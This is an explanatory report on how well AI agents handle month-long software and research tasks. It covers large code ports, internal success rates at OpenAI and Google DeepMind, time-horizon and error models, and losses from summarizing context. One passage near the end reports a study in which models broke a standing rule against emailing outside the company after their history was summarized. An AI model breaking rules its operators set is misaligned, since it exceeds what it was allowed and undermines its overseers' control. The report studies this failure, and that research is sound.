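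Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, says it took about $120,000 of AI usage and three weeks of his own time. He estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two before agents existed, and he calls a rewrite of this size unaffordable without them (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. But Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programming languages use it, so three weeks understates the human effort (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). However, no person read all 800,000 lines.

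For the compiler and both ports, the AI cost 15 to 21 cents per line of finished Rust. For Bun, that comes to about $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work, if Sumner's estimate is right. A good engineer costs far more, so price was not what kept agents from doing more.

### Why these projects went so well

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2026 that results like these follow a pattern. His essay, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, is about software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results a computer can check easily and cheaply. Greenblatt estimated that on such tasks, the public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years, given a good harness and a budget similar to the cost of hiring a person. That was roughly 20 times their horizon on METR's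 tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent with a good set of tests can recover from its mistakes. It writes or receives the tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and runs them again. A bad early decision usually delays the project rather than ruining it, because it shows up later as a failed test. If an agent could notice and fix every mistake, the length of the task would hardly matter. He therefore expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially.

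Easy checks also help during training, but Greenblatt thinks it matters more whether the agent can check its own work as it goes. He thinks agents do much worse when only the developers can check the result, and only slightly worse than that when checking is hard for everyone.

Greenblatt tested this on two large software projects, each of which he estimated would take 3 to 30 person-years. With one or two hours of written guidance, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project they came close to matching a commercial product, beating it in some respects but leaving bugs and missing features elsewhere. The code was poor, and he had to remind the agents about priorities, tell them to keep going and ask them to tidy up. He did not name the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates. The agents also didn't finish either project, and doing several months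 of work on a huge project is easier than completing a project of that length, because the agent can leave the hardest parts undone.

The result was very different on an AI research task, where the agents made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. Their work was again easy to check, but they had to improve something that experts had already optimised heavily. Greenblatt blames a shortage of good ideas and poor choices about which ones to pursue. One task isn't conclusive, but the result supports his claim that easy checking is not enough when the work needs new ideas.

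The other cases fit the pattern. MirrorCode's agents could run the original program as often as they liked, and Carlini's had GCC as a reference. GitHub's agents had the old Copilot software as a specification, and Sumner's had Bun's source code and a test suite that happened to be in TypeScript, so it worked unchanged on the new version. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and an error in a translated test could have hidden an error in the program. In the GitHub and Bun ports, people had also supplied the ideas years earlier. MirrorCode is harder in this respect because the agent has to work out a structure for the program without seeing the original's.

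These cases don't show how often agents succeed, because companies write about the rewrites that work, and a 50% horizon also depends on the ones that fail. MirrorCode's results include failures, which were still common in June, especially on the largest programs. Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades. Both ports fall in that range by their engineers' estimates, but an engineer steered each one, and agents working alone would presumably have done worse.

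The total hours also overstate how hard Bun's port was as a single task, because much of it consisted of files that agents could translate independently. Some of the work, such as untangling circular dependencies, required an understanding of the whole codebase, but no agent had to keep three person-years of work in mind. A single agent rebuilt gotree, so that project, though much smaller, is better evidence that an AI can carry out a month-long task like METR's.

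### Starting with nothing to copy

A new product has no old version to define correct behaviour, so someone has to decide what it should do. Developers often find that out by trial and error, as Engineer's Codex notes.

OpenAI built a software product from an empty repository, starting in August 2025. According to *Harness Engineering*, a summary of the company's account, its Codex agent wrote about a million lines of code over five months and people wrote none. OpenAI estimated that this took a tenth of the usual time. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes single runs that often lasted more than six hours, sometimes while the engineers slept. But the team grew from three engineers to seven, so people put in between 15 and 35 months of work. They specified what they wanted, designed the agents' working environment and built ways for the agents to check whether their changes had worked.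 The project is good evidence that agents can write all of a product's code, but it doesn't show that they could have run the project themselves.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with much less human involvement. An engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 helper agents around the clock for eight days. The operating system starts on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, file storage, windows and login screen.

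Of all these projects, this one comes closest to a month-long job given in a sentence or two. It is also one of the hardest to judge. There are many public examples of operating systems. It is easy to see whether an operating system starts, but it takes much longer to find out how well it protects files or handles unusual hardware. Bun's remaining faults appeared only after it had passed every test, and faults of that kind would not show up in a prototype that nobody depends on.

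Work inside AI companies often has no old version to copy and no cheap way to check the result. Greenblatt thinks agents could already do some of it on a large scale, such as building internal tools to a clear specification or writing a faster version of a precisely described experiment. Most research there needs expensive experiments to verify it, or good judgement to choose and interpret experiments. He was unsure about collecting and processing data, which is the work in the first section's training-set project. An agent could easily test whether its converters produce the right format, but it would have no existing dataset to check its choice of examples against.

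### The projects and the milestones

These projects can only show that agents have managed at least one project of about that size and kind. That isn't enough to show that agents have reached a milestone, because each milestone requires 80% success across a wide variety of projects.

A superhuman coder's agents must also each work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. By Epoch AI's estimates, the single agent that rebuilt gotree was between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person. Bun's port was fast mainly because so many agents worked at once. If all 64 had run for the full 11 days, they would have used about 17,000 agent-hours on work that Sumner thinks would take people about 6,000 hours. Many were idle for part of that time, but each was probably still nowhere near 30 times as fast as an engineer.

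| Project | Estimated human time | What agents could copy or test against | Nearest milestone | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree, in MirrorCode | 2 to 17 weeks | The running program, its documentation and tests | First: moderate size, clear instructions, tests | Prepared the task and tests; no help during the run |
| C compiler | Months to years | GCC and standard test suites | Between first and second: 100,000 lines | Set the goal and some of the design, built and improved the tests |
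| Greenblatt's two projects | 3 to 30 person-years each, of which agents did 3 to 12 months | In at least one, a commercial product to compare with; cheap tests | Between first and second, but unfinished | Wrote guidance, gave reminders about priorities and tidying |
| Bun | Three engineers for a year | The old source code and about 60,000 tests | Second: over 500,000 lines, with tests | Set the translation rules, watched the agents, corrected their instructions, approved the result |
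| GitHub Copilot | A team for one to two years | The old software and automated tests | Second: over 800,000 lines, with tests | Led the port, wrote connecting parts, reviewed changes |
| OpenAI's product | About ten times what the team spent | No earlier version | Partly third: no program to copy, but people supplied the details | Decided what to build, designed the environment and feedback |
| Operating system prototype | No estimate | No earlier version, but many familiar designs | Closest to third, as a prototype only | Set the task |

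## How do AI agents perform on everyday work inside AI companies?

AI agents are much less reliable on the everyday work of AI companies than their benchmark results suggest. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents, working without help, completed just under half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours and about a third of those that take four to eight. Lifland and Jurkovic's fifth milestone requires success on this kind of work. Even an eight-hour task is only a twentieth of a work-month.

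### How OpenAI measures its agents

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The 2028 system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

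That definition sets no success rate, and it allows a person to keep correcting the agent. An agent that completed a quarter of such tasks, with a researcher stepping in twice, could arguably qualify.

In the September report, OpenAI estimates success on tasks from researchers' own sessions with coding agents, so the tasks are whatever people needed that day. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent classifies how each task turned out, using evidence from the sessions. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, as a stand-in for difficulty. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

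In the September figures, a task could count as a success even if a human had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. In November, a second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration*, gave success rates for agents working without help. Between March and October, these rates rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

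Success rates differ greatly by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for users). A Russian-language article on the technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. The two lowest rates, for inference code and environments, are for building software, which is the core of a superhuman coder's job.

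OpenAI's staff still value the agents highly. In a survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). A separate survey asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. To keep an automated coder, a team would give up all of its software engineers. The survey question doesn't quite match that milestone, because a team can tolerate a shortage for three months that would ruin it over three years, but 40% is still well short.

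Failed attempts can take up little of a researcher's time if they are spotted quickly, which helps explain why people rely on agents that fail so often. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading this as three extra researchers. The figure measures running time, so an agent that works all day and fails still adds a full day.

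### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind published similar data in October, in the safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company found that AI was automating some parts of its research but people remained involved, and it did not see the whole process speeding up significantly.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), another iXBT article, reports that AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code. But people had handed just 11.9% of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a codebase) entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. About 88% of changes still needed a person's edits. Argon solved about half of the tasks in an internal test. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much it can do alone, because an engineer may have planned the change, corrected it and written the few lines that mattered most.

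### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam compared data from Google and OpenAI with what benchmark trends imply. At Google, agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after Naam raised it to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools.

The benchmark estimates are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with every gain of about five points on the index, so a newer model's score gives a rough estimate of its horizon. The estimates were about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

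OpenAI's published percentages give a partial check on Naam's adjusted figure. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two October rates, passes 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, but it suggests the order of magnitude is right.

Naam's objection, much like Witkin's, is that benchmarks favour tidy problems over the messier ones of everyday work, not that METR measures its own tasks badly. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon overcome even a hundredfold gap, which is only about seven doublings, so the more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict.

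### What could explain a gap of this size?

METR's November results suggest that the best models have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. For an agent with that horizon, METR's formula predicts success on about 91% of OpenAI's shorter tasks and 84% of the longer ones. This treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. The actual success rates were 46% and 35%.

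The difference between insiders and newcomers could explain much of this. METR's human times come from newcomers, and specialists may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for OpenAI's own engineers, a task it labels as three hours could take one of METR's contractors 30 hours. With a factor of ten, the benchmark would predict success rates of 57% and 43%, fairly close to the real ones. With a factor of three, it would predict 79% and 68%, and most of the gap would remain. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies.

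This would reconcile the two sets of figures, but it would not make the benchmark a better guide to superhuman coders, which have to match the insiders.

Ambiguous and impossible requests have a large effect on an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training run is slow, and the cause is a faulty machine that the agent has no permission to inspect. Better coding skills wouldn't help. If 19% of requests were like this, the agent would have to complete nearly 99% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of about 32. That reduction alone would be almost as large as the gap Naam found at OpenAI.

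But impossible requests can't explain OpenAI's results on longer tasks. With 19% of requests impossible, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should still complete 74% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Naam has already adjusted the 16-minute figure for impossible requests, so using them to explain the 33-fold gap would count them twice.

The table shows what these two explanations predict separately and together. The 15% figure is invented, and the tenfold difference is the top of the range.

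| Assumption | Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour horizon, no correction | 91% | 84% | 8 hours |
| Insiders ten times as fast | 57% | 43% | 48 minutes |
| 15% of requests impossible | 77% | 72% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Both | 49% | 36% | 10 minutes |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 16 minutes after Naam's adjustment, less before it |

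Together, the two corrections come close to OpenAI's results without assuming that agents are worse at real work than at METR's tasks. That doesn't prove the corrections are the right explanation. If insiders are only three times as fast, something else must account for a large share of the failures, and the messiness that Naam emphasises is the obvious candidate.

Errors by the classifier are a weaker explanation. Random mistakes about which tasks succeeded would pull every rate towards 50%, which would lower the 80% horizon, but they couldn't turn a true rate of 91% into 46%, because even a classifier that guessed at random would report 50%. The classifier would have to be biased against the agents, and it could as easily be biased in their favour. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers found that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of fixing, and a classifier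 might count some of that work as a success. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also overstate the agents' success rate if they do worst on the work that is hardest to judge.

Errors in the estimated human times could matter more. If the classifier's estimates were consistently a third of the true times, the effect would be the same as if the engineers were three times as fast. The human times for METR's longest tasks are mostly estimates too, so the error could be on either side of the comparison.

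### Is the gap growing?

These explanations can account for a growing gap only if their effects change over time. If insiders are always ten times as fast, or 15% of requests are always impossible, the measured horizon is shorter but still doubles at the same rate.

The measured growth could slow if researchers hand over harder tasks. OpenAI's September report describes people delegating higher-level and longer work as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. Researchers who can start many agents at once also have less reason to avoid tasks that an agent will probably fail. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at a time at their peak, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

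Changes in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on overall success. At the October success rates for each kind of work, moving a fifth of the delegated work from monitoring training runs to writing inference code would lower overall success by about 11 percentage points with no change in the model. That is nearly half the size of the rise from 23% to 46%. But the mix may have changed in a way that raised success. According to Infobae, OpenAI said that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks. They may have learned which jobs agents are good at.

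The published rates are only enough for a rough test of whether the gap is growing. By the same method as before, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a factor of 2.6. At METR's recent doubling times, it would have grown by a factor of 3.1 to 3.9 over those seven months. The gap at 50% success therefore grew by perhaps 20 to 50%.

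At an 80% success rate, the same method shows the horizon rising only from 13 minutes to 16, which would support Naam. But a small change in the data would change this result. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the horizon would have started at about six minutes and nearly tripled. Naam worked from monthly data, which is better than two endpoints, but June to October is a short period in which researchers' use of agents was changing quickly.

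For OpenAI's agents to succeed on 80% of their own company's month-long tasks, their time horizon on that work would have to grow from 16 minutes to a work-month, which is about 9.2 doublings. If it doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest pace, they would get there in the summer of 2029, about half a year later than the benchmark trend predicts after a tenfold correction for specialists. If it doubled only once a year, they would get there around the end of 2035.

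## Do small errors add up until a long task fails?

Small errors make a long task fail only if the agent doesn't notice and repair them. If an agent repaired nothing and avoided a fatal mistake in 99% of its hours, it would finish a fifth of month-long tasks. But an agent with good checks can make a mistake every day and still deliver working software. An error rate is therefore little help in predicting whether an agent will succeed on month-long projects unless we also know which errors it catches.

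### The half-life model

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If p is the chance of getting through one hour, the chance of getting through t hours is

S(t) = p^t = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

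If p is an agent's chance of getting through an hour without a fatal error, it needs p^160 = 0.8 to succeed on 80% of 160-hour tasks. That makes p 0.9986, or about one fatal error every 720 hours. The agent's 50% horizon would be 160 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 500 hours. In this model, every agent's 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours gets through 98.3% of its hours without a fatal error, and would have to make fatal errors about a twelfth as often to reach 80% on month-long tasks.

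Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part means failing the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Why the measured gap is wider

The gaps METR measured are wider than a factor of 3.1. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. In a discussion of Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's Thomas Kwa gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was apparently the same model, which makes the ratio nearly eight. The gap has not widened steadily, since Claude Mythos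 Preview's horizons (at least 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%) give a ratio of at least four. These ratios are rough because METR's horizons have wide margins of error.

We should expect a wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons if tasks of the same length differ in kind. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar work, on which its half-life is 400 hours, and half are unfamiliar work, on which it is 4 hours. Its overall 50% horizon is about 20 hours, nearly seven times its 80% horizon of about 3 hours. It would complete 38% of month-long tasks, whereas an agent with a single half-life of 20 hours would complete 0.4%. Nearly all of its successes would be on familiar work, and even if it completed every familiar task, its overall success rate on month-long tasks would be only 50%.

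Repeated attempts at METR's tasks show that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. If an agent's chance of success depended only on a task's length, all its attempts at a task should have had the same result about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did 83% of the time. It is harder to say how much tasks differ. Moss estimated so much variation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon fell from METR's 15 minutes to less than one minute. But a statistician who works with METR got 80% horizons for recent models that were about twice METR's, after handling tasks with estimated human times separately.

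The gap affects both how many month-long tasks agents can do now and how far they are from doing them reliably. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours and uses METR's S-shaped curve for the two wider gaps.

| Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | Success on 160-hour tasks now | 50% horizon needed for 80% success at 160 hours | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (half-life model) | 6% | 500 hours | 3.6 |
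| 5 | 23% | 800 hours | 4.3 |
| 8 | 28% | 1,280 hours | 5 |

If the gap is wider, we should see more impressive month-long successes early on and then wait longer for reliability. At METR's latest pace, the difference between the top and bottom rows is about five months.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis that an AI's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve, which lets the risk rise or fall as the task goes on, fitted every AI best when the risk fell. The risk fell even faster for people, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do better on very long tasks. A falling risk would be good news for month-long projects, because an agent that got through the first week without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

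But this conclusion doesn't follow, because differences between tasks can look like changes during a task. In the example of familiar and unfamiliar work, the risk on each kind of task is constant. The overall failure rate per hour falls as tasks get longer because the only long tasks that succeed are familiar ones. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture like this could produce any of METR's fitted curves with a gap of four or more.

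Zhao then used repeated runs to check whether the risk changes as the agent works. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a ten-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a comparable 20-hour task, since the agent faces 20 hours of risk either way. If the risk falls as the agent works, the single long run should do better. In METR's larger task set, two runs typically both succeeded about as often as one run of a task only 1.6 times as long. No model showed clear evidence that the risk fell, and several of the strongest showed signs that it rose.

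The evidence for a rising risk of failure is weak. The rise disappeared for the strongest models on the larger set when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. It could also occur because a 20-hour task is more than twice as hard as a 10-hour one, rather than because agents get worse as they go. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

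### How repair changes the curve

The half-life model counts only fatal errors, not the mistakes an agent makes and fixes. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once every ten hours of human work on average, or 16 times in a work-month, and repairs a fraction c of them. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the project, the chance of success is e^(−16(1−c)).

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success on a 160-hour task | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
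|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 9 million | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 20% | 69 hours | 22 hours |
| 95% | 45% | 139 hours | 45 hours |
| 98.6% | 80% | about 500 hours | 160 hours |
| 99% | 85% | 693 hours | 223 hours |

Repairing 99% of mistakes instead of 90% lengthens the horizon tenfold, as would making a tenth as many mistakes. But repairs take time and can introduce new mistakes, as they often did late in Carlini's compiler project. If half of all repairs cause another serious mistake, the agent has to deal with about twice as many in total.

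In the table, repair stretches the curve without changing its shape. The shape changes if the agent gets better at catching mistakes during the project, for example by building up a set of tests. Suppose it repairs 90% of the mistakes it makes in the first week and 99% of those it makes later. Its chance of finishing is 59% for a 160-hour project and 51% for a 320-hour project. Under the half-life model, the chance for the 320-hour project would be 59% squared, or 35%. This is one way agents' horizons on easily checked work could grow faster than exponentially, as Greenblatt expects.

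### Mistakes that no test catches

Some mistakes are much harder to catch than others. Suppose 15 of the 16 mistakes are ordinary bugs, and tests catch 99% of them. The other is a mistake in the design, which the agent has a 70% chance of noticing in time. On average, 0.15 bugs and 0.3 design mistakes remain, and the chance of success is 64%. Tests that caught every bug would raise it to 74%, still short of the 80% in Lifland and Jurkovic's milestones.

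In week one of the training-set project from the first section, the agent might choose a common format that doesn't record where each example came from. The converters would pass every test, because they would do what the format requires. In week three, the agent would need that information to find the test set that appears under an old name. A bug in one converter might take half an hour to fix, but to fix this mistake the agent would have to change the format, revise two weeks of converters and process the data again. If it never noticed the problem, the finished dataset could contain test questions.

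Agents fail more often when they don't recover from all their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of runs when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18% when they recovered from only some. Part of this difference may arise because easier tasks produce fewer errors, and ones that are easier to fix. The finding that partial recovery was no better than none also applies only partly to software. One wrong format can ruin a dataset, but the new version of Bun was useful despite 19 faults that its tests had missed.

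An agent's mistakes also remain in both the text it reads and the files it has changed. As the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) indicates, removing a mistake from the text can do harm if its effects remain. If a harness summarised a coding agent's history and left out a failed edit, but didn't undo the edit itself, the agent would lose its best clue to why the program no longer worked.

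### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models could carry out a long series of steps when they already had the plan and all the information they needed. Each model was given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right.

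Accuracy on individual steps also fell during the task, which the half-life model doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models did worse when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because training on text teaches models to continue in the same manner as the text so far, including its mistakes.

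Other experiments found similar effects. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), over 75% of models' wrong choices on multiple-choice questions repeated mistakes already in the conversation. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a small model's success rate fell by 6.1 percentage points when it saw its own failed program, but did not fall when it saw correct solutions to other problems. Starting over worked better than repairing the failed program for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion.

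Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All of these models are from 2025. Today's coding agents also reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a minor obstacle for them.

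Related failures may persist on messier tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. An agent that misreads why a test failed may base its next five repairs on the same wrong diagnosis. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that extra text hurt models' accuracy on a running count far more than on the current step. A coding agent can avoid this problem by writing a short program to keep the count, but it's harder to write one that keeps track of why the team rejected a design.

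### A million steps without an error

Error correction allowed a system called MAKER to finish a task of more than a million steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

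MAKER gave each move to several fresh agents running on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent saw the strategy, the previous move and the current position, but none of the earlier history. The agents answered independently, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

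If each answer is right with probability p, a move needs a lead of k votes, and the task has s moves, the chance of a perfect solution is at least about

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With one error per thousand answers, a single vote per move gives almost no chance of finishing. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so doubling the length of the task adds little to the number of votes needed per move.

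The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a check on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never made an error on the same move. In the full solution, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting helped only a little in their addition task. Voting may have helped less there because the voters shared a history that could contain mistakes, whereas MAKER's agents started without one.

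MAKER's method suits software work that people can cut into small pieces with checkable answers. The Bun port resembled it in some ways, with agents translating files separately and others reviewing each translation. Voting is less useful for design, because two good engineers' code would not match. The puzzle also came with a complete strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that dividing up a problem may itself be difficult, and they had only early results on getting agents to do it.

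Retries in software also help less when attempts share the same errors. Suppose a month-long project has 16 stages and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing them all is 19%. If a reliable check after each stage allows one retry, that chance rises to 85%, as long as the second attempt is independent of the first. But if the agent misunderstands one stage every time, retrying won't help. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents returned three times to 185 tasks they had previously got wrong, with up to two attempts each time. With plain retrying, they solved 9.7% of the tasks all three times. Giving them lessons from earlier repairs raised this to 18.9%.

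### What happens on longer runs

Larger experiments support the half-life model as a rough guide. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length. A constant failure rate per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success tended to stay high up to some length and then fall abruptly. A team that tests an agent only on week-long projects could miss a drop that comes in the third week.

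Results on short tasks can also fail to predict which model will do best on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in more than 23,000 runs. The best model on short tasks fell to fourth on the longest. Adding a memory system did not improve partial progress on long tasks for any model, and made it worse for six. The memory system was basic and the models were well behind the best of late 2026, so the memory result may not apply to the project notes that coding agents keep now.

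Some long runs go well for a while and then collapse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to how full the context window was, so a larger window might not prevent them.

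In software, a supervising program could sometimes limit the damage. If an agent repeated the same command for an hour, the program could stop it, restore the last version that passed the tests and start a new agent. The failure would then set the task back a day instead of ending it. But the program would not catch an agent that kept producing tidy, well-tested code based on a wrong decision from the first week.

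## Can an AI system keep to one goal for weeks?

AI systems can now keep to a clearly written goal through long runs, but they are much worse at remembering what they learn along the way. In the training-set project from the first section, a harness can show the original request to every new session, but the agent is much more likely to forget the colleague's remark that one test set appears under an old name. Without that remark, it could pursue the right goal for a month and still deliver a dataset contaminated with test questions.

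Information gets lost because a long run produces far more text than a model can consider at once. *The Horizon Gap* mentions runs of more than 20 million tokens in one business simulation, enough to fill a million-token context window 20 times. If the model summarized its work each time the window filled, and each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. Larger windows only partly help, because models' performance falls sharply as the text in the window grows, which *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) calls context rot.

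### What summaries lose

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse an agent performs after its history is summarized once. They took 200 tasks in web research, coding and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent then had to finish with no more actions than the original run had needed from that point.

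An agent working from a summary instead of its full history succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across the 12 models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. On coding tasks the average was about 74%. These figures probably exaggerate the loss from summarizing, since an agent can fail a task it has solved three times even with its full history, and the limit on actions left no room for extra steps. But the coding runs were short, averaging under 9,000 tokens, and each involved only one summary.

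When a summary left out something important, agents tended to repeat work they had already done, often until they ran out of actions. They were more likely to stop early with a wrong answer when the summary stated a guess as a fact. In the training-set project, for example, a summary could replace "one test set may be under an old name" with "test-set names checked", which would do more harm than leaving the remark out.

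The timing of summaries matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* describes a harness that summarised at fixed intervals and interrupted a model mid-reasoning. The summary left out four facts the model had already verified, so the model had to guess.

Summaries can also drop standing rules. *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it could see the full history, but after one tightly worded summary, the models broke it 30% of the time. Repeating the rule word for word after every summary brought the rate back to zero and took about 47 tokens.

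A harness can preserve the instruction "nothing from our test sets should be in it" in the same way, but it can preserve the colleague's remark only if the agent identifies it in the first week as something that will matter in the third.

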